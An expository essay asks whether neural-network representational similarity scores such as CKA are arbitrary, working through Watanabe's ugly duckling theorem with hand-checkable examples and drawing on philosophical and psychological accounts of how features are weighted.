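# Is similarity between neural network representations arbitrary? Watanabe's theorem and measures such as CKA

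## Comparing the internal representations of two networks

A representational similarity measure is a formula that takes the activity inside two neural networks, recorded on the same inputs, and returns one number for how alike that activity is. One of the best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought it to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Researchers use these scores to argue that two models have learned much the same thing, or that further training has left a layer unchanged. But a theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 shows that any two distinct objects are equally similar if every possible feature counts equally, which seems to make similarity meaningless until someone decides which features matter. Either the theorem does not apply to neural networks, or every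 such score weights some features more than others, and that weighting needs a justification.

### What a layer produces

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is one number, called the neuron's activation. A layer of three neurons therefore turns a photograph into three numbers, and a layer of a large language model turns a piece of text into thousands. The activations for n inputs form a table called the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a layer's representation as this matrix. A representation in this sense depends on both the layer and the list of inputs.

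Comparing two tables column by column, neuron 1 against neuron 1, fails because the numbering of neurons within a layer carries no information. If two neurons in the same layer are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, every output of the network stays the same, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. Training starts from random weights and favours no neuron of a layer over another, so the random start determines which neuron ends up with which feature, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*.

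Networks from separate training runs usually differ in more than the order of their neurons, so reordering one network's neurons usually doesn't make it match another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained the same image classifier four times from different random starts and got almost equal accuracy each time (58.65% to 58.84%). They then paired each neuron with the neuron in another run whose activations correlated best with its own. In the first layer, the correlations of these pairs ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3. Groups of neurons in different runs often covered the same set of directions, but the individual neurons divided up that set differently.

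Matching neurons are even rarer in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random start. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation in the other copies exceeded its best correlation in a randomly rotated version of the same layer by more than 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, and in the small one 4.16% did. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found 5.71% in the small model late in training, but 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues concede that there is no principled threshold. The few matching neurons seem to be important. When Nandan and colleagues set them to zero, the model's predictions shifted substantially, while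 setting the unmatched neurons to zero had little effect.

Part of the explanation may be that a network spreads each feature over several neurons. In the small trained models of *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), runs with different random starts learned many of the same features but distributed them differently over the neurons, and almost no neuron reached a correlation of 0.5 with any neuron of another run. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds, however, that the layout is slightly consistent across language models. It compares how well neurons match before and after a random rotation, using twelve groups of grammatical test sentences. The unrotated neurons match better on average in all twelve groups, but only by 0.003 to 0.045, and the difference is statistically significant in eight. A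 measure that relied on neuron-by-neuron matches would therefore miss most of what two networks have in common.

### What researchers want from a score

The first reason to compare networks comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. Researchers in this field usually study one model at a time, and find things such as a direction in activation space that governs whether a chat model refuses a request. Gurnee and colleagues explain that if models learn the same mechanisms, a detailed analysis of one helps explain them all, and something like a periodic table of circuits becomes possible. They add that if every model is different inside, careful manual work on one is hard to justify, and the effort should go into automated methods.

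Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether findings about one model carry over to another, using eleven chat models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map from the activations of one model to those of the other. They sent the first model's refusal direction through the map, added the result to the second model's activations, and counted how often the second model refused harmless requests. A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised recovery to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. Findings can therefore carry over between models, but how well two models appeared to correspond depended heavily on the inputs used to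 compare them.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses similarity scores to predict which findings will transfer between models, which is less laborious than fitting maps and steering models. The average CKA between language models there is 0.875 in the layers before the model settles on its answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper infers that findings about how models process input should generalise across architectures and that findings about late reasoning circuits probably will not. This may be right, but it depends on CKA giving weight to the same things that the circuits depend on, which is not guaranteed. Armstrong and colleagues read a direction for the correctness of answers at three quarters of the way through their models, and when the map was fitted on suitable prompts, the direction kept 88% to 98% of its benefit in the new model. This result does not refute the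 inference, since a single direction is much less than a reasoning circuit and the layers may not be comparable, but it is a reason to be careful about predicting transfer from a similarity score.

The other motive is to find out what training does to a layer, by comparing a network with an earlier version of itself. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of the same model on identical text: the original, one after "mid-training" (an extra stage on mathematics, code and science texts), and one after reinforcement learning on top of that. On mathematics prompts, the last layer of Granite-3.3 had a CKA of about 0.63 with the original after mid-training. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing by this measure, with every layer staying above 0.998 in all three models studied. Yet in one of them, LLaMA-3.1, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct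 solutions on held-out mathematics problems from 43.1% to 64.6%. Tiny differences may add up over the thousand or so tokens (word fragments) of a typical solution, or CKA may give hardly any weight to what changed, but the score alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

How much a layer changes during fine-tuning is a poor guide to its importance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They recorded which layers changed most, and separately estimated which components each task relied on by corrupting the input and tracing the effects. The two rankings were largely unrelated.

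Researchers still use similarity scores to support broader arguments. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite the similarity of representations across random initializations, architectures and even kinds of data as evidence that such a theory is possible. They add that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure.

### Four small networks

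A small example that can be checked by hand makes the vocabulary easier. Four networks receive the same four photographs: a cat indoors (input 1), a cat outdoors (input 2), a dog indoors (input 3) and a dog outdoors (input 4). Networks A, B and C each have a layer of three neurons, and network D has a layer of one.

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1, 2) | 1 |
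| 2 | (2, −1, −0.5) | (2, −0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1, −2) | 1 |
| 3 | (−2, 1, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5, −1) | (−0.5, 1, −2) | −1 |
| 4 | (−2, −1, 0.5) | (−2, −0.5, 1) | (−0.5, −1, 2) | −1 |

Judging by the plus and minus signs alone, the first neuron in networks A, B and C separates cats from dogs, and the second separates indoors from outdoors. The third groups the indoor cat with the outdoor dog, and the outdoor cat with the indoor dog. Everyday language has no word for this last distinction, but it splits the four photographs as cleanly as the other two do. These are the only three ways to divide four things into two pairs. The three networks draw the same distinctions and differ only in how strongly they draw them, with sizes of 2, 1 and 0.5 in A, 2, 0.5 and 1 in B, and 0.5, 1 and 2 in C. Network D only separates cats from dogs.

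**Centring.** Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so a representation of n inputs is a cloud of n points. Centring subtracts each neuron's mean over the inputs, which moves the cloud's mean to the origin without changing the points' positions relative to each other. In matrix form, this means multiplying the activation matrix by H, the identity matrix minus a matrix whose every entry is 1/n. The columns in the table above sum to zero, so these four representations are already centred.

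**Gram matrix.** The inner product of two inputs is calculated by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding the results. For inputs 1 and 2 in A it is 2×2 + 1×(−1) + 0.5×(−0.5) = 2.75. The Gram matrix is the n-by-n table of these products for all pairs of the n inputs, and its first row in A is 5.25, 2.75, −3.25, −4.75. In a centred cloud, an entry is large when two points lie far from the middle on the same side, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The table's size doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so A, which has three neurons, can be compared with D, which has one. The table can also be used to calculate the distance between any two inputs, since the squared distance is the sum of their two diagonal entries minus twice their shared entry. For inputs 1 and 2 in A, this is 5.25 + 5.25 − 2×2.75 = 5.

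**Principal directions and variance.** The first principal direction of a cloud of points is the one along which the points spread out most, and each later one is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance along a direction is the mean squared distance of the points from the middle, measured only along that direction. In A, the principal directions happen to coincide with the three neurons, although in a real network a principal direction usually mixes many neurons. The variances in A are 4, 1 and 0.25, and multiplying them by the number of inputs gives the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, 16, 4 and 1.

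**Orthogonal and invertible linear transformations.** An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the cloud and preserves all distances, all angles and the Gram matrix. Reordering the neurons is a special case. An invertible linear transformation may also stretch, squash or shear the cloud, but it can always be undone because it never flattens the cloud completely. Halving the second column of A and doubling the third gives B. Dividing the first column of A by 4 and multiplying the third by 4 gives C. No invertible linear transformation turns D into A, because D has lost two of the three distinctions.

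Stretching the activations changes their geometry but need not change the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the output stays the same if the next layer's weights undergo the inverse transformation. For example, a layer that gives the first neuron of C four times the weight receives the same signal as it would from A. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) demonstrates the change in geometry on an image classifier. The more unevenly the transformation stretched the activations, the more the angles between images shifted and the more images acquired different nearest neighbours, while the network computed the same function throughout.

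**Whitening.** One way to remove such differences is to rescale the cloud along each principal direction until all the variances are equal, which turns the cigar into a ball. *SEMASIA* (2026), a collection of representations for research on aligning models, whitens representations before aligning them to remove each space's own scale and correlation structure. In one experiment in *Gauge Freedom*, on images of handwritten digits, the variances ran from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 after it. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes whitening as removing invertible linear transformations from a representation; at most a rotation or reflection remains. In the example, whitening divides the columns of A by 2, 1 and 0.5, and A, B and C all become the same table of plus and minus ones, without even a rotation or reflection between them.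 The squared distance between any two inputs in this table is 8.

Without whitening, the distances are far from equal. In A, the squared distances from input 1 to inputs 2, 3 and 4 are 5, 17 and 20. In C, they are 20, 17 and 5. The photograph closest to the indoor cat is therefore the outdoor cat in A but the outdoor dog in C, although both networks encode the same three facts about every photograph. In B, the distances are 5, 20 and 17, so the outdoor cat is still the closest, but the order of the two dogs is reversed. In D, the distances are 0, 4 and 4. No rescaling can separate the two cats in D because they are at the same point.

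## Watanabe's theorem: counting all features makes every pair equally similar

In networks A, B and C, the photograph closest to the indoor cat depended on how strongly the network encoded each of its three distinctions. We could avoid favouring any distinction by listing every possible one and counting each once. Watanabe's theorem shows that every pair of different objects would then be equally similar.

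The theorem concerns n distinct objects. A feature is any yes-or-no predicate, such as "is a cat", and predicates that are true of the same objects count as one feature. Two objects share a feature if both have it. If we count one feature for every possible set of these objects, then every pair of objects shares the same number of features.

### Counting the classes

The proof counts the classes that two objects share. Forming a class means deciding for each of the n objects whether it is in or out. These n two-way decisions give 2^n classes, including the empty one and the one that contains everything. Each object belongs to 2^(n−1) classes, because the other n−1 decisions remain open once it is in. Any two distinct objects share 2^(n−2) classes, because n−2 decisions remain open once both are in.

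Another 2^(n−2) classes contain neither object, so the two objects match on 2^(n−1) classes, half of the total. They differ on the other half, with 2^(n−2) classes containing only the first object and 2^(n−2) containing only the second.

For the four photographs, there are 16 classes. Each photograph belongs to 8 of them, and each pair shares 4. The two cats share "is a cat", "is a cat or is indoors", "is a cat or is outdoors", and "is a cat or a dog". The indoor cat and the outdoor dog share "is a cat or is outdoors", "is a dog or is indoors", "is a cat or a dog", and "is an indoor cat or an outdoor dog". Both lists have four entries, though most people would find the list for the two cats more natural.

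Gomide, in *Aprendizagem de Máquina*, a set of university lecture slides, reaches the same total by sorting the classes by size. A class of r objects that contains a given pair needs r−2 more members from the remaining n−2 objects. The number of ways to choose them, added up over all sizes, is again 2^(n−2). For the photographs this gives:

| Size of class | Number of classes | Containing a given photograph | Containing a given pair |
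|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made much the same count in a 1972 essay, *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. The French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), gives the simplest case: if the universe held only three things, any two of them would belong together to exactly two classes, the class of those two and the class of all three. Goodman leaves out the empty class, so n things form 2^n − 1 classes. Any two things still belong together to 2^(n−2) of these, and neither belongs to 2^(n−2) − 1.

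Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story of the ugly duckling, a young swan that grows up among ducks. If all features count equally, the swan is as similar to a duckling as two ducklings are to each other. Watanabe's example, which Wikipedia's *Ugly duckling theorem* reproduces, has three ducklings and two starting features, "first" and "white". One duckling is first and white, another is white but not first, and the third is neither. "And", "or" and "not" can combine two features into sixteen predicates, but since no duckling is first without being white, these pick out only eight classes of ducklings. Any two ducklings agree on four of the eight, whether or not both are white.

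The complete list grows very fast with the number of starting features. According to 37steps, a blog on pattern recognition, k yes-or-no features allow 2^k different descriptions of an object, and there are 2^(2^k) ways to assign yes or no to those descriptions. Each way is one feature on the complete list, so ten starting features give 1,024 descriptions and a list whose length is a 309-digit number. Two objects agree on exactly half of this list whether they differ in one starting feature or in all ten.

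A second proof, also in Wikipedia, shows more clearly why the size of the original difference doesn't matter. Suppose one duckling is white and another is not. Each predicate on the complete list can be paired with one that gives the opposite answer for white ducklings and the same answer for all others. If the two ducklings agree on a predicate, they disagree on its partner, and vice versa, so they agree on exactly half of the list. The proof needs only one difference between the ducklings, so further differences don't change the result.

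### From the count to the paradox

So far this is only counting. It takes two further assumptions to turn it into a claim about similarity, as the philosopher Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, explains. The argument has three premises:

1. Any two things that don't satisfy all the same predicates have a fixed number of possible predicates in common. The number that only one of them satisfies is also fixed, and is the same for both.
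2. There is a property for every possible predicate, so to count shared predicates is to count shared properties.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many each has that the other lacks.

Together these imply that any two different things are equally similar. A raven is then as much like a writing desk as it is like a magpie. Blumson measures similarity by dividing the number of properties that two things share by the number that at least one of them has. They share 2^(n−2) properties, and each has another 2^(n−2) that the other lacks, so the ratio is 1/3 for every pair, whatever n is. (The proportion of agreements is 1/2 instead, because it also counts the properties that both things lack.) Another formula that used only these counts would give a different constant, but it would still be the same for every pair.

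The premise about the fixed number of shared predicates depends on the list being closed under "and", "or" and "not". Blumson first merges predicates that necessarily apply to the same things, because being triangular and being trilateral should count as one similarity between two shapes, not two. Closure then guarantees that a finite list consists of a few most specific predicates, called atoms, and everything that "or" can make out of them. For the throw of a die, the atoms are the six predicates "lands one" to "lands six", which give 2^6 = 64 predicates in all. "Lands on an even number", for example, joins three atoms with "or". Each throw satisfies exactly one atom, and throws with different results satisfy different atoms, so the proof above works with atoms in place of objects. Goodman's shorter argument assumes from the start that every set of things corresponds to a property, whereas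 Blumson gets the same numbers from ordinary words and the three logical connectives.

One could reject the second premise by denying that "is a cat or is outdoors" is a real property that belongs on the list. Philosophers call the view that only some predicates correspond to properties a sparse conception of properties. Blumson shows that shortening the list doesn't always make some pairs more similar than others. If the list leaves out only the predicates that nothing satisfies, the resemblance between any two different things remains 1/3, since no pair shared those predicates. If the list keeps only the atoms, each thing has a single property that nothing else has, so the resemblance between any two different things is zero.

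A well-known theory by the philosopher David Armstrong has the same problem. On this theory, "and" can join two properties into a new one if something has both, but "or" and "not" never produce a property. Suppose an object is red and square, and both of these are properties. Then "red and square" is a property too. But "red" is equivalent to "red, or red and square", which joins two properties with "or". The theory allows this only if the two joined properties are the same, so being red would have to be the same as being red and square. By the same reasoning, being square is the same as being red and square, and hence the same as being red. It follows that no object has more than one property, and that different objects never resemble each other.

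Blumson instead gives up the premise that only the number of properties matters, and lets some properties count for more than others. This also covers the sparse conceptions, because leaving a property out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

Philosophers often describe the problem as one about infinity. Blumson cites David Lewis, who wrote that any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike. But the paradox doesn't require infinity, since it already arises for the four photographs, which have only sixteen classes between them. The infinite version needs some extra assumptions, for instance that any infinite collection of predicates has a possible predicate equivalent to joining them all with "or". These assumptions hold automatically for a finite list, so rejecting them doesn't resolve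 the finite paradox. With infinitely many properties, Blumson's ratio becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined, instead of 1/3.

### The result as a Gram matrix

The theorem also has a matrix form, which makes it easier to compare with measures such as CKA. The derivations in this subsection and the next are this report's own.

Write the complete list as a table F with one row per object and one column per class, with a 1 where the object belongs to the class and a 0 where it doesn't. The inner product of two rows is the number of classes that contain both objects. The Gram matrix of F therefore has 2^(n−1) everywhere on the diagonal and 2^(n−2) everywhere else. If I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix whose every entry is 1, this is

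FFᵀ = 2^(n−2) (I + J).

Centring multiplies this matrix by H on both sides. J disappears, because all its entries are equal and subtracting the mean leaves zero. The identity turns into H, because HH = H: centring a second time has no further effect. What remains is

H FFᵀ H = 2^(n−2) H.

Using the entries of FFᵀ, the squared distance between two objects is 2^(n−1) + 2^(n−1) − 2×2^(n−2) = 2^(n−1). This equals the number of classes on which the objects disagree, because each disagreement adds 1 to the squared distance.

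For the four photographs, the Gram matrix has 8 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. After centring, these become 3 and −1, and the squared distance between any two photographs is 8. The photographs therefore sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Their positions vary equally in every direction, so no principal direction stands out. Whitening networks A, B and C gave the same centred Gram matrix, so three columns of equal strength can space the photographs as evenly as all sixteen classes do.

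### Unequal weights that change nothing

It is tempting to conclude that any unequal weighting would solve the problem. But many unequal weightings still make every pair equally similar.

Suppose that the weight of a class depends only on its size, with w_r as the weight of each class of r objects. Any given pair belongs to the same number of classes of size r as any other pair, namely the number of ways to choose r−2 objects from n−2, written C(n−2, r−2). The total weight that two different objects share is therefore

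the sum over r of w_r × C(n−2, r−2),

and this doesn't depend on which objects they are. The total weight of the classes that contain a single object is also the same for every object, because it is the sum of w_r × C(n−1, r−1). The weighted Gram matrix again has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, and centring again leaves a multiple of H. All the objects are still equidistant, and the weights have only changed the common distance.

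Weighting features by rarity alone therefore still makes every pair equally similar, though it may seem sensible to count a shared unusual property for more than a shared common one. For the four photographs, let a class of size r have weight 1 − r/4. Each pair belongs to one class of size two, with weight 1/2, two classes of size three, with weight 1/4 each, and the class of all four, with weight 0, so the shared weight is 1 for every pair. Blumson considers a family of weightings in which more specific predicates never count for less than the more general ones they entail. The rule above belongs to this family, so its requirement alone doesn't make some pairs more similar than others either.

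Weights stay the same under every swap of the objects exactly when they depend only on class size. To make some pairs more similar than others, a weighting has to give different weights to at least two classes of the same size, and so treat some objects differently from others. For example, suppose we triple the weight of "is a cat" and "is a dog" and leave the other fourteen classes at 1. Two animals of the same species now share a weight of 6, while a cat and a dog still share 4. The squared distance is 8 within a species and 12 between species. Tripling "is indoors" and "is outdoors" instead would pair the photographs by location. The arithmetic is the same if we triple the classes that group each indoor animal with the outdoor animal of the other species, which would make the indoor cat most similar to the outdoor dog.

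Even giving different weights to classes of the same size doesn't always make some pairs more similar than others, because the effects can cancel. Suppose that, among the classes that leave out the outdoor dog, those with two photographs have weight 2 and those with one or three have weight 0. Every other class has weight 1. Each pair of photographs still shares a total weight of 4, and each photograph still has a total weight of 8, so all the distances are unchanged.

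### Short lists

The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed, short list of features. If we count only "is a cat" and "is indoors", the indoor cat agrees with the outdoor cat and the indoor dog on one feature each, and with the outdoor dog on none. Similarity then varies between pairs, but it depends on which features are listed. Adding the feature "is an indoor cat or an outdoor dog" removes the variation, because every pair of photographs then agrees on exactly one of the three features.

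Exchanging one feature for another can also change which objects are most alike. Gomide describes people by whether they are blind in the right eye and whether they are blind in the left. Someone blind only in the right eye then differs from someone blind only in the left on both features, and from someone with full sight on just one. Gomide's alternative list replaces "blind in the left eye" with "both eyes are the same". Now the two people blind in one eye differ on one feature, and the person blind only in the right eye differs from the person with full sight on both. Either list can be worked out from the other. Gomide adds that the two people blind in one eye might well count as similar for a practical purpose, since both could drive a car.

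Logic doesn't determine which features are basic and which are combinations. Goodman's best-known example is the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. To an English speaker, "grue" is a contrived combination of "green", "blue" and a date, but in a language that started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would be the combination. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue emeralds and the ugly duckling as two examples of the same kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

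In practice, people who build pattern-recognition systems rarely use anything close to the complete list of features. According to 37steps, they start with a few measured features and consider adding combinations of them. They then find that so many features would make their classifiers overfit the training data, so they go back to the original list or add only a few combinations. The resulting similarities vary between pairs, but they are biased towards whatever features happened to be measured.

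Some writers draw a much stronger conclusion from the theorem. Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who argue in a book on biodiversity that classifying by overall similarity is hopeless, because if any characteristic at all counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike. This is correct if every characteristic counts the same. But the theorem covers only equal weights, so it doesn't show that all weightings are equally good. Similarity may need a weighting, but concluding that every weighting is arbitrary also requires assuming that there is never a good reason to prefer one to another. Goodman comes close to this assumption. He allows that shared properties could count according to their importance, but objects that importance changes with context and with the interests of whoever is comparing. That claim needs a separate argument, because counting classes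 can't establish what importance depends on.

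## What could justify giving some features more weight

Whether Goodman's objection about shifting importance makes every weighting arbitrary depends on what "arbitrary" means, and people use the word for three different complaints.

Calling the weights arbitrary can be any of three complaints. The first is that somebody chose them without a reason, for instance by tossing a coin to decide that "is a cat" and "is a dog" will count triple. The second is that they suit only a particular purpose. A vet would sort the four photographs by species and an interior designer would sort them by location, and both would be right. The third is that the facts don't determine the weights. The vet may know everything about the animals and still have no basis for deciding whether species should count three times as much as location or four times.

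One of these complaints can apply to a weighting even if the others don't. The vet's weights depend on a purpose, but there is a reason for them. No fact about roads requires people to drive on the left, but once everyone in a country does, there is a very good reason to keep doing so.

### The purpose of the comparison

Goodman gives the example of suitcases at an airport check-in desk. A bystander may notice their shape, colour and material, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Which suitcases are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them. Another example has three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but for a thirsty person the two glasses of water are the similar pair.

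Motion is also relative, and physicists handle that by stating a frame of reference. Goodman argues that a similar remedy doesn't work for similarity. Once we state the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes redundant, because "similar in being red" just means that both are red. If we don't state a respect, the claim excludes nothing. For example, any new measurement lies on some curve that also passes through all the earlier ones, so the prediction that the future will resemble the past is always correct but doesn't tell us what the next measurement will be.

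In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe counts relativity from logic and language as one of at least three types. *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) argues that concepts have to merge with a kind of evaluation whose values depend on the occasion, which is closer to Goodman's point about interests.

Goodman's suitcase example doesn't fully support his conclusion. The pilot has an obvious reason to compare suitcases by how heavy they are, and can use scales to find which are most alike. Goodman grants that similarity is perfectly definite within a context and becomes hopelessly ambiguous only outside it. So feature weights depend on a purpose, but there are reasons for them, and the facts may fix them once the purpose is clear.

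The argument that similarity is superfluous works when a comparison rests on a single shared property. It is much weaker when a comparison requires several properties with different weights, as Goodman agrees many do. For example, when "is a cat" and "is a dog" counted triple in the previous section, the shared weights were totals over sixteen classes, and no statement of the form "both are cats" can replace those totals.

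Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, make a similar reply from psychology. They point out that listing the respects in which two things are similar leaves out how people combine them. Research on categorization suggests that people multiply matches and mismatches instead of adding them. If one mismatch halves the similarity, a second leaves a quarter of it, whereas adding would leave nothing. They also suggest that a person who hears only that quaggas are similar to zebras would guess that quaggas have hooves, even though nobody has said in what respect they are similar. They give no data for this example, but it is plausible.

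Only Goodman's claim about overall similarity, meaning similarity with no purpose or context, still stands. The reply does not give this kind of similarity a fixed value.

### Properties that are more natural than others

If properties had an objective ranking, it could justify the weights without appeal to a purpose. David Lewis contrasted the sparse conception of properties with an abundant one, on which there is a property for every possible predicate. Sharing a sparse property makes two things genuinely alike. In a passage that Blumson quotes, Lewis says that listing the fundamental ones, such as the charges and masses of particles, is a task for physics, so the list would be discovered, as the periodic table was.

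But ordinary things seldom resemble each other in these respects. The electrons in two cats have the same charge, but so do the electrons in a cat and a dog. One could build properties such as "is a cat" out of the fundamental ones, but this requires a rule for which combinations count. Armstrong's theory collapsed even with "and", the least controversial way of combining properties, because it implied that no object has more than one property. Blumson infers that more controversial ways will probably do worse, so he keeps every property on the list and gives each one a weight.

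Blumson's weights come from a number p between 0 and 1, which he calls the property's peculiarity. The weight is 1 − p. In his first version, p follows the rules of probability:

- p is never negative.
- A property that everything has gets p = 1.
- If nothing can have both A and B, then p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

It follows that "red and square" weighs at least as much as "red", and "red or square" weighs at most as much as "red". This is reasonable, since things that are both red and square have more in common than things that are only one or the other.

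Blumson finds that the addition rule has odd consequences for colours. Suppose red is as peculiar as yellow, and orange is as peculiar as purple. Then "red or orange" must have the same weight as "yellow or purple", even though red things look like orange things and yellow things don't look like purple ones.

A more serious problem, which Blumson doesn't list, is that these weights leave all objects equally far apart, just as when all classes counted equally. For any class that contains the first of two objects but not the second, the class of everything else contains the second but not the first. By the addition rule, the peculiarities of these two classes add up to 1, so their weights do too. There are 2^(n−2) such pairs of classes, so the differences between any two objects have a total weight of 2^(n−2), whatever the classes' peculiarities. For any two of the four photographs, this total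 is 4.

Blumson's second version escapes this. It only requires p(A or B) to be at least p(A) + p(B), so a mixed bag of things may be more peculiar than the sum of its parts. For the photographs, the following values satisfy the rule:

| Class | Peculiarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Any single photograph | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Is a cat", "is a dog" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The other four classes of two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
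| Any three photographs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All four photographs | 1 | 0 |

Two cats now share features weighing 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6, and their differences weigh 4.6. A cat and a dog share features weighing 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3, and their differences weigh 5.2. So this rule allows some pairs to be more similar than others, but it doesn't determine which. The rule would hold equally well if "is a cat" and "is a dog" exchanged values with "is indoors" and "is outdoors", or if the favoured classes were the two that group each indoor animal with the outdoor animal of the other species.

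Blumson leaves open whether the weights are objective degrees of naturalness, as Lewis would have it, or subjective degrees of importance. He compares them with probabilities, whose rules also hold whatever probability turns out to be. But the rules for weights don't determine the right values, such as how natural "is a cat" is, just as the rules of probability don't determine the chance of rain.

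The word "grue" from the previous section is a problem for the view that a predicate is natural if it supports successful predictions. Every emerald examined before the date in the definition of "grue" was both green and grue, so the two predicates have the same record of success. People who expect the next emerald to be green already give "green" more weight. A defender of naturalness can reply that this difficulty affects every prediction in science, and nobody gives up science because of it. That is a good reply, and it gives the predicates of successful sciences a better claim to weight than invented ones. It doesn't help much with the photographs, since species and location are both legitimate predicates.

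Blumson's proposal also has trouble with continuous quantities. A 2-kilogram object is more like a 3-kilogram object than a 10-kilogram one, so presumably some property that only the first two share, such as having a mass between 1 and 4 kilograms, has positive weight. But they also share infinitely many more specific properties, such as having a mass between 1 and 3.5 kilograms, or between 1 and 3.6. Because these are more specific, each must have at least as much weight. The total is infinite, and Blumson acknowledges that the degree of resemblance is then undefined.

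### How people compare things

Psychologists also noticed that any two things share an endless list of features. In a 1985 paper on concepts, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin considered what plums and lawnmowers have in common. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, neither can hear well, and a person can drop either. People don't think of such features when they compare a plum with a lawnmower, so something must select the relevant ones. Murphy and Medin argued that this selection explains most of why people group things together, and that similarity is at least as much a consequence of a coherent concept as a cause of it.

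Medin and colleagues think that people do much of the selecting of features while they compare things. In one experiment they showed 24 students pairs of drawings and asked what the two had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One had either three or four prongs, depending on whether a bump at the edge counted as a prong. Half the students saw it next to a drawing with exactly three prongs, and the other half saw it next to one with exactly four.

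Students mostly read the ambiguous drawing in the way that fitted its partner. For each set of drawings, an average of 15.75 students described it in line with the partner they saw and 4.86 in line with the one they didn't see. This also happened when they listed differences, where a student might write, for instance, that one drawing had a warped fourth prong. With unambiguous drawings, students instead mentioned a feature more often when the partner lacked it. A theory that starts with a fixed list of features for each object and then assigns weights can't explain how students read the ambiguous drawings, because the list itself depended on the comparison.

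The weight people give a feature also depends on the alternatives. The psychologist Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that people give more weight to features that help sort the whole set. Poland and Hungary were communist at the time, so politics was the obvious way to divide the first set, while Norway made geography more obvious in the second. A separate group of people had sorted the countries in these ways.

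Medin and colleagues conclude that similarity is highly flexible but also lawful, because the weights people give to features change with the comparison in predictable ways. This is good evidence that people don't choose their weights at random. But it doesn't show that they ought to use those weights, since a population could share a systematic bias.

One answer is that the weights have proved useful. A hiker does well to be careful around an unfamiliar snake that looks more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake, and Medin and colleagues presume that human perception evolved to pick up such likenesses. If so, human weights have a justification that depends on human needs. Relying on similarity alone can also lead to a wrong guess, as an experiment by Lance Rips shows. People imagined an object three inches across and judged it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to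 be a pizza, presumably because pizzas vary in size and quarters don't.

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, gives up counting shared properties altogether. In a passage that Blumson quotes, he writes that keeping only the natural ones doesn't help, because there are still arbitrarily many. His theory of conceptual spaces instead treats objects as points in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or weight. The closer two points are, the more similar the objects. A simple version of the distance is

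d(x, y) = √( Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of the two objects on dimension i, and wᵢ is the weight of that dimension. The kilogram problem disappears, since two is one unit from three and eight units from ten.

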